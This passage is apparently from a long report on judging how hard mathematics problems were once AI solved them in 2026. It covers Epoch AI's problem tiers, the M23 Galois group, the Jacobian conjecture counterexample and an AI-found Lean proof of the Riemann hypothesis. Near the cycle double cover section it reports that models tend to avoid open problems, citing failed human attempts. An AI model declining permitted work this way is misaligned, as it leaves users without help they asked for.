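| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical paper solved such a problem, but few people outside the subfield would notice | Surfaces of a special type, in characteristic 3, with arbitrarily many singular points |
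| Major advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution | A polynomial whose symmetries form the group $M_{23}$ |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know, and it could be one of the year's best results | An algorithm that tells whether a knot comes undone after one crossing change |

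When more than one tier seemed plausible, the board chose the lower one, because downgrading a problem after it was solved would be disappointing.

These tiers rate notability. To gauge difficulty, Epoch AI also asked the pilot's contributors to guess how many mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, and the answers ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. It then asked how long the most suitable mathematician in the world would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving the problem. Those answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

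The contributors generally stressed that their time guesses might be no better than noise. Epoch AI thinks the wide range of guesses still carries a little information, which seems fair for the extremes. The longest guess, "3–10 years", is roughly 140 times the shortest, "1–4 weeks", based on their geometric means (more than five years and about two weeks). Even if one of them were wrong by a factor of ten, their order would be the same. But guesses of, say, three months and one year could easily be in the wrong order.

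The time guesses are also hard to score, because nobody will ever have the best-suited mathematician work on each problem full-time. The actual time to a solution depends on who happens to work on it. The number of attempts is better evidence because it is about the past, and someone could at least check it against the literature.

Contributors also estimated the chance that a problem has a solution the verifier could accept. The object being sought might not exist, or it might be too big for the verifier to check. For the pilot, Epoch AI aimed for a chance of at least 80%, though mathematicians who gave estimates between 50% and 80% often said they were very uncertain. By July it thought that between 10% and 40% of the problems were probably unsolvable in this sense, and an AI's failure to solve those problems is not evidence about its ability.

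Mathematicians judge a problem's difficulty partly by what they believe is true, and those beliefs can be wrong. Epoch AI leaves out problems that ask for a counterexample to a conjecture most mathematicians believe. The rule is sensible, but it would have excluded the most celebrated AI result of early 2026, a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture.

### Caveats written in advance

Epoch AI describes the collection as essentially a preregistration of how interesting the problems are. It also wrote down, before anyone had solved one, the circumstances in which a solution would deserve less credit:

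- A person, not the AI, supplied the conceptual part.
- An existing result had already done most of the work, and the people who tried the problem didn't know about it.
- A company ran an enormous conventional search, so the solution needed less insight than expected.
- The verifier accepted something that wasn't the achievement the contributor had in mind.
- AI turned out to be especially good at problems that a program can check, so progress doesn't carry over to other mathematics.

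Writing these down early makes it harder to invent a new objection after each success, but the first solved problem shows that it is still possible.

### The hypergraph problem

Will Brian contributed a question that he and Paul Larson had raised in a 2019 paper but could not answer then or in several later attempts. It can be described using a club in which every member sits on at least one committee. Someone picks some of the committees and counts the members who sit on exactly one of them. $H(n)$ is the largest possible size of a club in which this count never exceeds $n$, whichever committees are picked. For $n=2$, for example, a club of three works if each pair of members forms a committee.

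Brian and Larson had a construction that gives clubs of size $k_n$, where $k_1=1$ and

$$k_n=\lfloor n/2\rfloor+k_{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}+k_{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

(The brackets mean rounding down.) This gives $k_2=3$ and $k_{15}=43$. The task was to beat $k_n$ by a constant factor, with the improvement already present at $n=15$.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro during the pilot phase. In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian called it "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting." He had wondered about this approach before, "but it seemed hard to work out." Epoch AI reported that Brian had predicted a solution would be publishable in a standard specialty journal and fairly likely to raise new questions, and that he stood by this after seeing it.

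Epoch AI then gave the problem to other models, four times each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded in two of their four runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in one. Three earlier or weaker models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, never did. Four failures are weak evidence about any one of these models, since a model that succeeds half the time would still fail all four runs about 6% of the time. But the first three models succeeded in five of twelve runs and the other three in none of twelve, which suggests that the problem went from nearly out of reach to fairly routine within about one generation of models. No one could have predicted from the contributors' guesses about human effort which models would solve it.

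On July 31 Epoch AI removed the problem from the collection because it judged that the problem did not meet its minimum bar for notability, "regardless of the content of the AI solution." One argument for the removal is that the lowest tier now requires a problem to be at least ten years old, and this one dated from 2019. But insufficient notability wasn't among the caveats written in advance, and the decision came after the solution. Epoch AI had done the same in March, removing another problem because no solution to it would be publishable in its own right. That problem's page also records an AI-generated solution.

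Epoch AI may well have been right both times, but a reader can't tell whether it would have examined either problem as closely if it had stayed unsolved. Hindsight bias affects sensible people too, and difficulty ratings protect against it only if the raters don't change them after a problem is solved.

### Solved, removed and relabelled

Three more of the problems fell in the summer of 2026.

| Problem | Tier | Date | Who solved it |
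|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey-style hypergraphs | Moderately interesting | Pilot phase, removed July 31 | GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by Barreto and Price |
| The 2-adic absolute Galois group | Solid result | July 28 | David Turturean, mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro |
| The Mathieu group $M_{23}$ | Major advance | Marked as solved August 11 | Six mathematicians with help from AI |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Not stated in the changelog | Marked as solved August 12 | Three people and Claude |

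$M_{23}$ is the clearest case of mathematicians correctly judging a problem to be hard. The Galois group of a polynomial consists of the shuffles of its roots that preserve all the algebraic relations between them. The inverse Galois problem is whether every finite group is the Galois group of a polynomial with rational coefficients. There are 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit into no infinite family. Huang, Jackson and colleagues write in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* that researchers settled the question for 25 of them between 1984 and 1989, leaving only $M_{23}$, a group of about ten million shuffles of 23 objects.

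The problem then stayed open for 37 years, and UConn's *Kyu-Hwan Lee and collaborators solve outstanding problem in Galois theory* reports that it resisted repeated attempts. This is unusually good evidence of difficulty, because mathematicians had methods that worked on every similar case and saw them fail on this one. Before the problem was solved, Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* rated a solution as a major advance. *Third SAIR competition*, the announcement of a contest about Galois groups, noted that people had found polynomials for 4,952 of the 4,953 relevant groups on up to 23 roots. It left the last group out of the contest as "likely to be quite a difficult problem."

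Huang and colleagues found an explicit polynomial of degree 23. Epoch AI first marked the problem as solved by humans, because one author said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between human and AI reasoning, and another credited people with some of the most important decisions. In September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions where AI was instrumental but didn't work alone, and changed the status of several problems. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when a yes-or-no answer is needed. So the statement "AI has solved a major advance" could change from false to true through a change in labelling policy alone.

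Size 668 had been a famous gap in the known Hadamard matrices for two decades. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge announced a matrix of that size on X, along with matrices for every other missing size up to 2000, and described the work as "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude. The size 668 result was labeled "solved by AI" from the start, though only provisionally. A single approach could apparently handle all the missing sizes up to 2000, which had looked like separate hard problems.

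Epoch AI has removed several unsolved problems from the collection. In July it removed the knot problem, which had been its example of a breakthrough, and one about a surface with many singularities, because their verifiers weren't reliable enough at identifying correct solutions. In September it dropped a problem about stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients after losing confidence that any counterexample would be small enough to check. The removals don't show how hard the problems are, but they leave fewer problems for comparing difficulty ratings with outcomes.

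### Whether the ratings predicted anything

The hypergraph problem was in the lowest tier, the 2-adic Galois group in the next and $M_{23}$ in the third. They were solved in that order, as one would expect if notable problems tend to be harder. But three problems would fall in any particular order one time in six by chance, so this is weak evidence. Hilbert's failure with his three problems is weak evidence for the same reason.

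A real test would compare the tiers' solve rates. Suppose there are 12 problems in the lowest tier and 12 in the highest, and AI solves six of the first group and one of the second. If the tiers were irrelevant, a split at least this favorable to the lower tier would occur only about 3% of the time. The collection is large enough to produce such a result, provided Epoch AI stops removing problems for reasons that depend on whether someone has solved them. Even then, solve rates could reflect effort as well as difficulty, because AI companies may work harder on the problems that would bring the most attention.

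For now, the reasons mathematicians give for a problem's difficulty look more reliable than their numerical estimates. When David Roe submitted the 2-adic problem, he suggested that the main obstacle was that "the answer is likely to be messy." His remark pointed to a problem that needed patient work, which is easy for a machine, rather than something deeper, as one might have expected from a question dating from 1982. With $M_{23}$, specialists could point to the methods that had worked on the other 25 groups but not on this one. Such reasons can be wrong, as Hilbert was about $2^{\sqrt2}$, but other experts can examine them before the problem is solved, which they can't do with a bare guess of "3–10 years."

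## Does a short proof or small counterexample show that the problem was easy?

A short solution may make a hard problem look easy. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, was open from 1939 until July 2026, when a formula of about 70 characters disproved it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. For example, $(x,y)\mapsto(x+y^2,\,y)$ is a polynomial map, and a second one, $(x,y)\mapsto(x-y^2,\,y)$, undoes it.

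Near any point, a polynomial map is almost linear. The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which that linear map multiplies volumes, with a minus sign if it produces a mirror image. The linear map flattens space when the determinant is zero. Otherwise, the polynomial map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be undone locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a single polynomial map undoes the original map everywhere. With one variable this is obvious, because only a straight line $ax+b$ has a constant slope.

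Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable version of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of variables in 1939. Stephen Smale put it on a 1998 list of problems for the next century. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the famous mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both claimed proofs that contained subtle errors.

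A counterexample has to combine two properties, a constant non-zero determinant and two points that land on the same spot. Each is easy to arrange without the other. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a map with both on X. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem, and Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. The map is

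$$F(x,y,z)=\Big((1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\;\; y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\;\; 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\Big).$$

### Checking it by hand

At $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, every term that contains $x$ or $y$ vanishes. Only the $z$ in the first coordinate is left, so the output is $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$.

At $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, the product $xy$ is $-\tfrac32$, so $1+xy$ and $4+3xy$ both equal $-\tfrac12$. The three coordinates of the output are

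$$\begin{aligned}
\left(-\tfrac12\right)^3\cdot\tfrac{13}{2}+\tfrac94\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)\left(-\tfrac12\right)&=-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14,\\
-\tfrac32+3\cdot\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{13}{2}+3\cdot\tfrac94\cdot\left(-\tfrac12\right)&=-\tfrac{12}{8}+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0,\\
2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}&=0.
\end{aligned}$$

Two different points land on $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so nothing can undo $F$. A third point, $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$, lands there too.

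Checking that the determinant is $-2$ everywhere takes longer but is routine. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks it in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The paper also proves that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. Kraus's two-dimensional version remains open, though computer calculations have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100.

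### Why a small answer can be hard to find

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thought the counterexample mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials." Their number can be estimated.

Each coordinate of $F$ has degree at most 7. A polynomial of that degree in three variables has $\binom{10}{3}=120$ coefficients, so three of them have 360. The largest coefficient in $F$, once multiplied out, is 12. If each coefficient can be any whole number from −12 to 12, the number of maps is

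$$25^{360}\approx10^{503}.$$

Only 16 of the 360 coefficients in $F$ are non-zero. Suppose that somebody had known in advance that 16 terms would be enough, though not which ones. That would still have left

$$\binom{360}{16}\times24^{16}\approx3\times10^{49}$$

maps. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about $10^{33}$ years. Other counterexamples may be hiding among these maps, but a blind search would be hopeless unless there were astronomically many.

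Checking a map takes minutes, so this is an extreme case of the generator–verifier gap. But the $10^{49}$ figure assumes a solver with no ideas, so it is an upper bound on the problem's difficulty. A good idea can greatly reduce the work.

One such idea is symmetry. If we double $x$, halve $y$ and divide $z$ by four, the outputs of $F$ change by the same factors in reverse order. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that this symmetry and two simple conditions on the terms leave exactly the 16 terms that appear in $F$, but they couldn't explain the coefficients.

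The symmetry also makes the coefficients much easier to find. For a general map of degree 7, the determinant is a polynomial of degree up to 18, and all $\binom{21}{3}-1=1{,}329$ of its non-constant coefficients must be zero. That gives 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns, so a solution looks very unlikely. With the symmetry, the determinant depends only on $xy$ and $x^2z$. A map with those 16 terms gives at most 17 equations in 16 unknowns, which a computer algebra program could probably solve. But nobody had a reason to try this particular symmetry until they had seen $F$.

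### Tao's reconstruction

The day after Alpöge's post, Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. It tries to explain the map while relying on as few surprising coincidences as possible. The explanation starts from school algebra and goes roughly as follows.

1. Multiply a linear polynomial $L=as+bt$ by a quadratic one, $Q=cs^2+dst+et^2$. The product is a cubic with coefficients $ac$, $ad+bc$, $ae+bd$ and $be$.
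2. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors. Any one of them can serve as $L$, with the other two making up $Q$. So three different pairs have the same product, and merging points is what a counterexample needs to do.
3. Doubling $L$ and halving $Q$ also leaves the product unchanged. To rule this out, require that $a^2e-abd+b^2c=1$. The left-hand side, the "resultant", is zero exactly when $L$ and $Q$ share a root. Since it equals 1, the root of $L$ stays apart from the roots of $Q$. If the cubic changes slightly, one can still tell which root belongs to $L$, so multiplication can be undone locally.
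4. Keep only the cubics in which the coefficient of $s^2t$ is 1, so that $ad+bc=1$. Five unknowns with two equations leave a three-dimensional set. It looks curved, but polynomial formulas in three free coordinates describe all of it. The map from those coordinates to the other three coefficients of the cubic is $F$, apart from trivial changes of variable.

We can see this at work in the hand check. The shared output $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$ stands for the cubic $s^2t-\tfrac14t^3$, which factors as $t\,(s-\tfrac12t)(s+\tfrac12t)$. The three points are the three ways to choose $L$:

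| Point | $L$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$ | $t$ | $(s-\tfrac12t)(s+\tfrac12t)$ |
| $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $s-\tfrac12t$ | $t\,(s+\tfrac12t)$ |
| $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $-(s+\tfrac12t)$ | $-t\,(s-\tfrac12t)$ |

Only step 4 needs some luck. Up to symmetry, there are three kinds of condition to try in that step, so anyone who had completed the first three steps would have had three cases to examine instead of $10^{49}$ maps. One of the three works, though Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why it does.

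Tao had the finished map to work back from, so his explanation can make $F$ seem easier to find than it was. Mathematicians have multiplied polynomials for centuries and have used resultants since the 19th century at the latest, but for 87 years nobody knew that these were the right tools. Claude may or may not have taken a similar route. Alpöge had not yet published the prompts or the model's output when Monash Lens reported on the result.

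The reconstruction also weakens Blumberg's remark that there are a lot of polynomials. It shows that $F$ comes from a natural operation, so the counterexample is more than a lucky find among so many polynomials.

### Two short proofs by people

Some human proofs are just as surprising. A Boolean function takes $n$ yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. Its sensitivity is the largest number of inputs that could each change the answer if flipped alone. In 1992, Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy asked whether sensitivity is closely tied to several other standard measures of the function's complexity. The same year, Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial turned this into the question of whether marking more than half the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube always leaves some marked corner with many marked neighbors.

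In July 2019, Hao Huang of Emory University proved that some marked corner always has at least $\sqrt n$ marked neighbors. The paper has six pages, and the main argument is short enough to give here. Define tables of numbers by

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_n=\begin{pmatrix}A_{n-1}&I\\I&-A_{n-1}\end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row and column of $A_n$ stands for a corner of the cube, and an entry is 1 or −1 if the two corners are neighbors and 0 otherwise. Multiplying $A_n$ by itself gives $nI$, so its eigenvalues are $\sqrt n$ and $-\sqrt n$, and half of them are positive because the diagonal entries add up to zero. Now delete the rows and columns of the unmarked corners, which are fewer than half. By a 19th-century theorem of Cauchy's, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining table is still at least $\sqrt n$. But no eigenvalue of a table of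 0s, 1s and −1s can exceed the largest number of non-zero entries in a row. So some marked corner has at least $\sqrt n$ marked neighbors.

A student who has taken linear algebra can follow Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture in an afternoon, but specialists took 27 years to find it. Huang had worked on the problem on and off since 2012.

The Gaussian correlation inequality is similar. Suppose darts land around the center of a board in a bell-shaped pattern, and two convex shapes are each symmetric about the center. According to the inequality, the chance that a dart lands in both shapes is at least the product of its chances of landing in each one. Statisticians stated the general version, for any number of dimensions, in 1972. Thomas Royen, a retired German statistician, proved it in July 2014. He split the random quantities into two groups, gradually increased the correlation between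 the groups from zero to its true value, and showed that the probability of landing in both shapes never falls.

The seven-page paper appeared in a little-known journal, and most specialists didn't hear of it until the end of 2015. Donald Richards, a statistician at Pennsylvania State University, told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that he had worked on the inequality for 30 years.

These cases suggest that a short proof can be evidence that a problem was hard, if many people had already tried to find one. People find the easy short proofs early, so one that they missed through decades of serious attempts was probably hard to find. This argument doesn't apply to neglected problems, because nobody has looked for the easy proofs.

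### Hindsight bias

In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiment on the feeling that something was obvious all along. Participants read a short passage about the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. One group didn't learn the outcome, and each of four other groups read that a different outcome had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the information in the passage.

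| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate by those told that this was the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

An outcome seemed much more likely to people when they believed it had happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked participants who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, but their estimates were still too high.

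This carries over to mathematics only in part. Fischhoff's groups read contradictory endings to the same war, so the shifts can't all have been justified. A solved problem, by contrast, provides real information. Someone who suspected that every proof of the sensitivity conjecture would need a thousand pages should change their mind after seeing Huang's. They can reasonably conclude that the problem needed less machinery than people thought, but not that it needed less searching. Fischhoff's participants also weren't experts on the war, although later researchers found the same bias in physicians judging diagnoses.

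The second experiment is probably more relevant. To judge how hard a solved problem was, mathematicians have to imagine not knowing the key idea, and Fischhoff's participants were bad at this kind of task. Jacob Tsimerman warned of the same difficulty with the unit distance proof. One could test for it directly by showing some specialists only a theorem and others the theorem with its proof, then asking both groups how long a good mathematician would need to prove it.

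### When few people looked in the right place

A problem with a short solution may not have been hard, even allowing for hindsight bias. Some problems stay open because people avoid them or look for the answer in the wrong direction.

In the 1970s, several mathematicians conjectured that every network without a bridge (a link that is the only connection between two parts) has a "cycle double cover", a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. For the network formed by a tetrahedron's corners and edges, the outlines of the four faces are such a cover. The outlines of the regions also work for any bridgeless network that can be drawn on paper without crossings. The difficulty is with networks that can't be drawn this way.

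OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the conjecture in July 2026. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Noga Alon says the conjecture is well known and much studied, "and surprisingly, the proof is short." The model needed few new ideas and mostly combined and extended existing methods.

In the same article, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it, so it stays open and keeps its reputation. He expects AI to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

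The prompt that OpenAI released gives this idea some support. It included instructions not to dismiss the conjecture because it was unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours on it before giving up. Many mathematicians report that without such instructions, models tend to avoid open problems and cite failed human attempts as the reason. Models learn from what people write, so it wouldn't be surprising if a problem's reputation for difficulty discouraged people too.

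The Jacobian conjecture fits this explanation fairly well. Segre and Gröbner were trying to prove it. The calculations up to degree 100 covered two dimensions, while a counterexample of degree 7 existed in three. In 2017, a Math Stack Exchange user noted that, for all anyone knew, "some smart undergraduate" could write down a counterexample. More people searching in three dimensions might have found one decades ago. It's hard to tell how many searched there, because people rarely publish failed searches. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* reports that mathematicians had been divided over whether the conjecture was true. That would suggest that some looked for counterexamples, but the only source it gives for the division is an answer from Claude.

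Sutherland's explanation fits the human examples less well, because Huang and Richards each spent years on their problems. Even when most people have looked in the wrong place, finding the right place is part of solving the problem. But a newcomer, human or machine, who never shared the mistaken consensus may find the problem much easier, which would make the solution weaker evidence of their ability.

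### The Riemann hypothesis

The longest solution so far belongs to the most famous problem. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied the function

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\frac1{4^s}+\cdots$$

The sum makes sense when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and the function extends naturally to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's other zeros have real part ½. It implies that the number of primes up to $x$ never differs from a standard estimate by much more than $\sqrt x$.

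In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the Riemann hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than it had been a week earlier. On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from October 6 to November 16. The August article may well have been right about the state of the field at the time. But even if it now seems obvious that the hypothesis was about to be proved, informed people didn't expect it three months earlier.

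The proof borrows from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a related problem about finite number systems. To show that a certain set of points is small, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every point of the set, with high multiplicity. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros counted with multiplicity, so if each point counts $m$ times, there can be at most $d/m$ points. Multiplicity has no obvious meaning for whole numbers, so Claude imitated it with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to $X$, the chain has about $\sqrt X$ links.

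*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate is an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes. The first step uses this bound to rule out zeros with real part greater than ½, and the second uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros with real part between 0 and ½.

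Alpöge published no paper, only 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines and almost no comments. By that evening, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) had recorded that every file compiled and that independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. The next day the Lean community declared "full confidence" in it. But according to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and put this one last.

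### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

A proof's length is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty, because the same problem can have proofs of very different lengths. The proof announced first had 17 million lines. Five days later, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter proof passed all the checks.

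Unused code accounted for very little of the difference. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes volunteers who tried to delete everything the final theorem didn't depend on and found that this would remove only about 8% of the lines. The original proof therefore used more than 90% of its lines, though nearly all of them were unnecessary for proving the theorem. The volunteers also found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the original. The rest built the tools that argument needed, including established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

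Machine-written text can also be long-winded. Claude drafted a version in ordinary language that was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Thomas Bloom found the page count more surprising than the claim of a proof. The draft's first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be greater or less than ½.

Even after this kind of pruning, line count is a poor measure of how hard a problem was. The short version of the Riemann proof is about as long as Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, which has roughly 73,000 lines. The unit distance proof, including all its background, has 1.2 million lines, about 16 times as many, but hardly anyone would call the unit distance conjecture 16 times as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. Line counts depend on how much of the background Lean's library already contains and on whether anyone has shortened the proof.

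A long proof would be good evidence of difficulty if we knew that no short one existed, because every solver would have to produce something long. But a published proof only shows that the shortest one is no longer than that. A long human proof isn't necessarily correct either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

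By early December, people were beginning to understand the argument but had not yet written a complete version for human readers. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove them. On December 2, Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short derivation of the hypothesis. It also leaves a key part of the estimate unproved, so readers still have to rely on Lean for that part.

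## Are the problems that are hard for people hard for AI?

Decades of failed attempts are good evidence that a problem is hard for people, but they are useful for measuring AI only if problems that are hard for people are also hard for machines. If the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated, solving an 80-year-old problem would show no more about a model's ability than solving one posed last week.

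They are surely related to some extent, so the question is how closely. Suppose that every problem has a human difficulty and a machine difficulty, that both follow bell curves, and that their correlation is $\rho$. Take a problem that is two standard deviations harder than average for people, and a mediocre model that solves only problems of below-average machine difficulty. The chance that it solves this one is

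$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. This comes to 50% for $\rho=0$, 12% for $\rho=0.5$ and 0.4% for $\rho=0.8$.

With $\rho=0.5$, the mediocre model solves about one in eight of the problems that people find very hard and fails on half of those they find average. Someone who heard only about the successes would greatly overrate the model. With $\rho=0.8$, it would almost never solve a very hard problem, so a single success would be strong evidence that a model is better than mediocre.

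### Litt's case against measuring difficulty by human time

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto argued for a loose connection in an interview that Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, a podcast, released on January 29, 2026. The episode's title was "AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time". ("Jagged" means good at some tasks and bad at others that look no harder.)

Litt told Epoch AI that the time a person needs to solve a problem is not a great way to think about its difficulty. The best school students get about an hour and a half for each Olympiad problem. He thinks a professional mathematician would take longer on many of them, because professionals are less motivated and are used to trying everything, while a contest needs only a limited set of techniques. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT-5.6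 Pro has since twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem on which Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time.

Litt suggests thinking of a model as one more mathematician. He knows people who are much better at mathematics than he is but probably couldn't have proved his theorems as quickly as he did, because they think differently. A model will likewise have its own strengths and weaknesses. But there are many mathematicians and, by his count, only three or four strong models, which tend to solve the same problems.

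He also thinks that a question that requires a lot of reasoning from a person may mostly test a model's knowledge. A person who gets stuck often has to work out that some intermediate result might be true and would help, and then prove it. A model that has memorized the literature may already know that result.

### How his predictions turned out

Litt's forecasts of AI progress were much too cautious. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." In the interview he gave a 15% chance that one of the existing approaches to the hypothesis would succeed within ten years. He expected at most one Millennium Prize Problem to be solved in that time, whether by people, AI or both, and none by AI alone. Less than ten months later, two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, had been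 solved with AI, though one can argue about whether AI solved them alone.

In March 2025, Litt made a related bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt offered 3 to 1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes him in February as expecting to lose.

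His list of weak fields also became outdated. In the interview, he said models were strong in optimization but "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory. By the end of November, AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebraic geometry and ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros in number theory.

He did better on individual problems. He said the $M_{23}$ problem was probably hard but mainly needed attention, and that a "Manhattan project" would solve it. The project that solved it was quite small. Chiou reports in *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* that six mathematicians who had never worked together chose the problem at a workshop in May and solved it with AI in under three months.

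Litt was also partly right about the Riemann hypothesis. He expected a proof to resemble André Weil's proof of an analogous statement about finite number systems. Claude's proof uses ideas from that area, but it is modeled on Sergei Stepanov's later method rather than Weil's.

Litt also says in the interview that for many research questions, only about ten people know what the words in the statement mean, so a problem may stay open because none of them has had time for it. If there were many such neglected easy problems, AI should soon solve a lot of them. In January it hadn't, which he took as mild evidence that there weren't many. By the same reasoning, the hundreds of solutions since then suggest that there were. But the models also improved enormously over that period, and we can't separate the two explanations by counting solutions.

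### Why the two kinds of difficulty come apart

**Breadth.** A person usually knows a few areas well, while a model has been trained on the literature of all of them. This breadth contributed a lot to the unit distance proof and to a result on quantum games from the summer of 2026. In these games, two players answer a referee's questions without communicating, though they may share entangled quantum particles. The result concerns games that the players can't be sure of winning, and how fast their chance of winning all $n$ of them falls as $n$ grows if they play them simultaneously. The answer isn't obvious because the players can coordinate their answers across games.

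Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that the chance falls at least as fast as some power of $1/n$, but left open whether it falls exponentially. An OpenAI model proved that it does. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) that the proof starts where his earlier paper stopped and adds techniques that operator theorists and functional analysts probably know between them. So the problem may have needed someone who knew both literatures. But GPT-5.5 presumably knew a lot about both too, and it made little progress when Yuen tried it on the problem a month earlier.

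**Patience.** Litt says that even a simple search for an example can take him several days, and he usually has something better to do. With a model, such attempts take little of a person's time. Noam Elkies of Harvard gives an example in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (Elkies, 2026). In 2007 he described a family of curves without printing its equation, whose coefficients have about 800 digits in total. He expected reconstructing it to be a difficult exercise. To his surprise, nobody sent him a solution until August 2026, when Michael Rubinstein did so with help from the AI models Claude and Grok. It's unclear how many people had tried, since recovering an equation that Elkies already had would bring little recognition.

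A mathematician who spends ten years on a famous problem and fails may have little to show for it. Andrew Granville told Kakaes that many number theorists his age had found the Riemann hypothesis too intimidating to aim for. This career risk doesn't apply to a model, although OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture suggests that a model can pick up people's pessimism.

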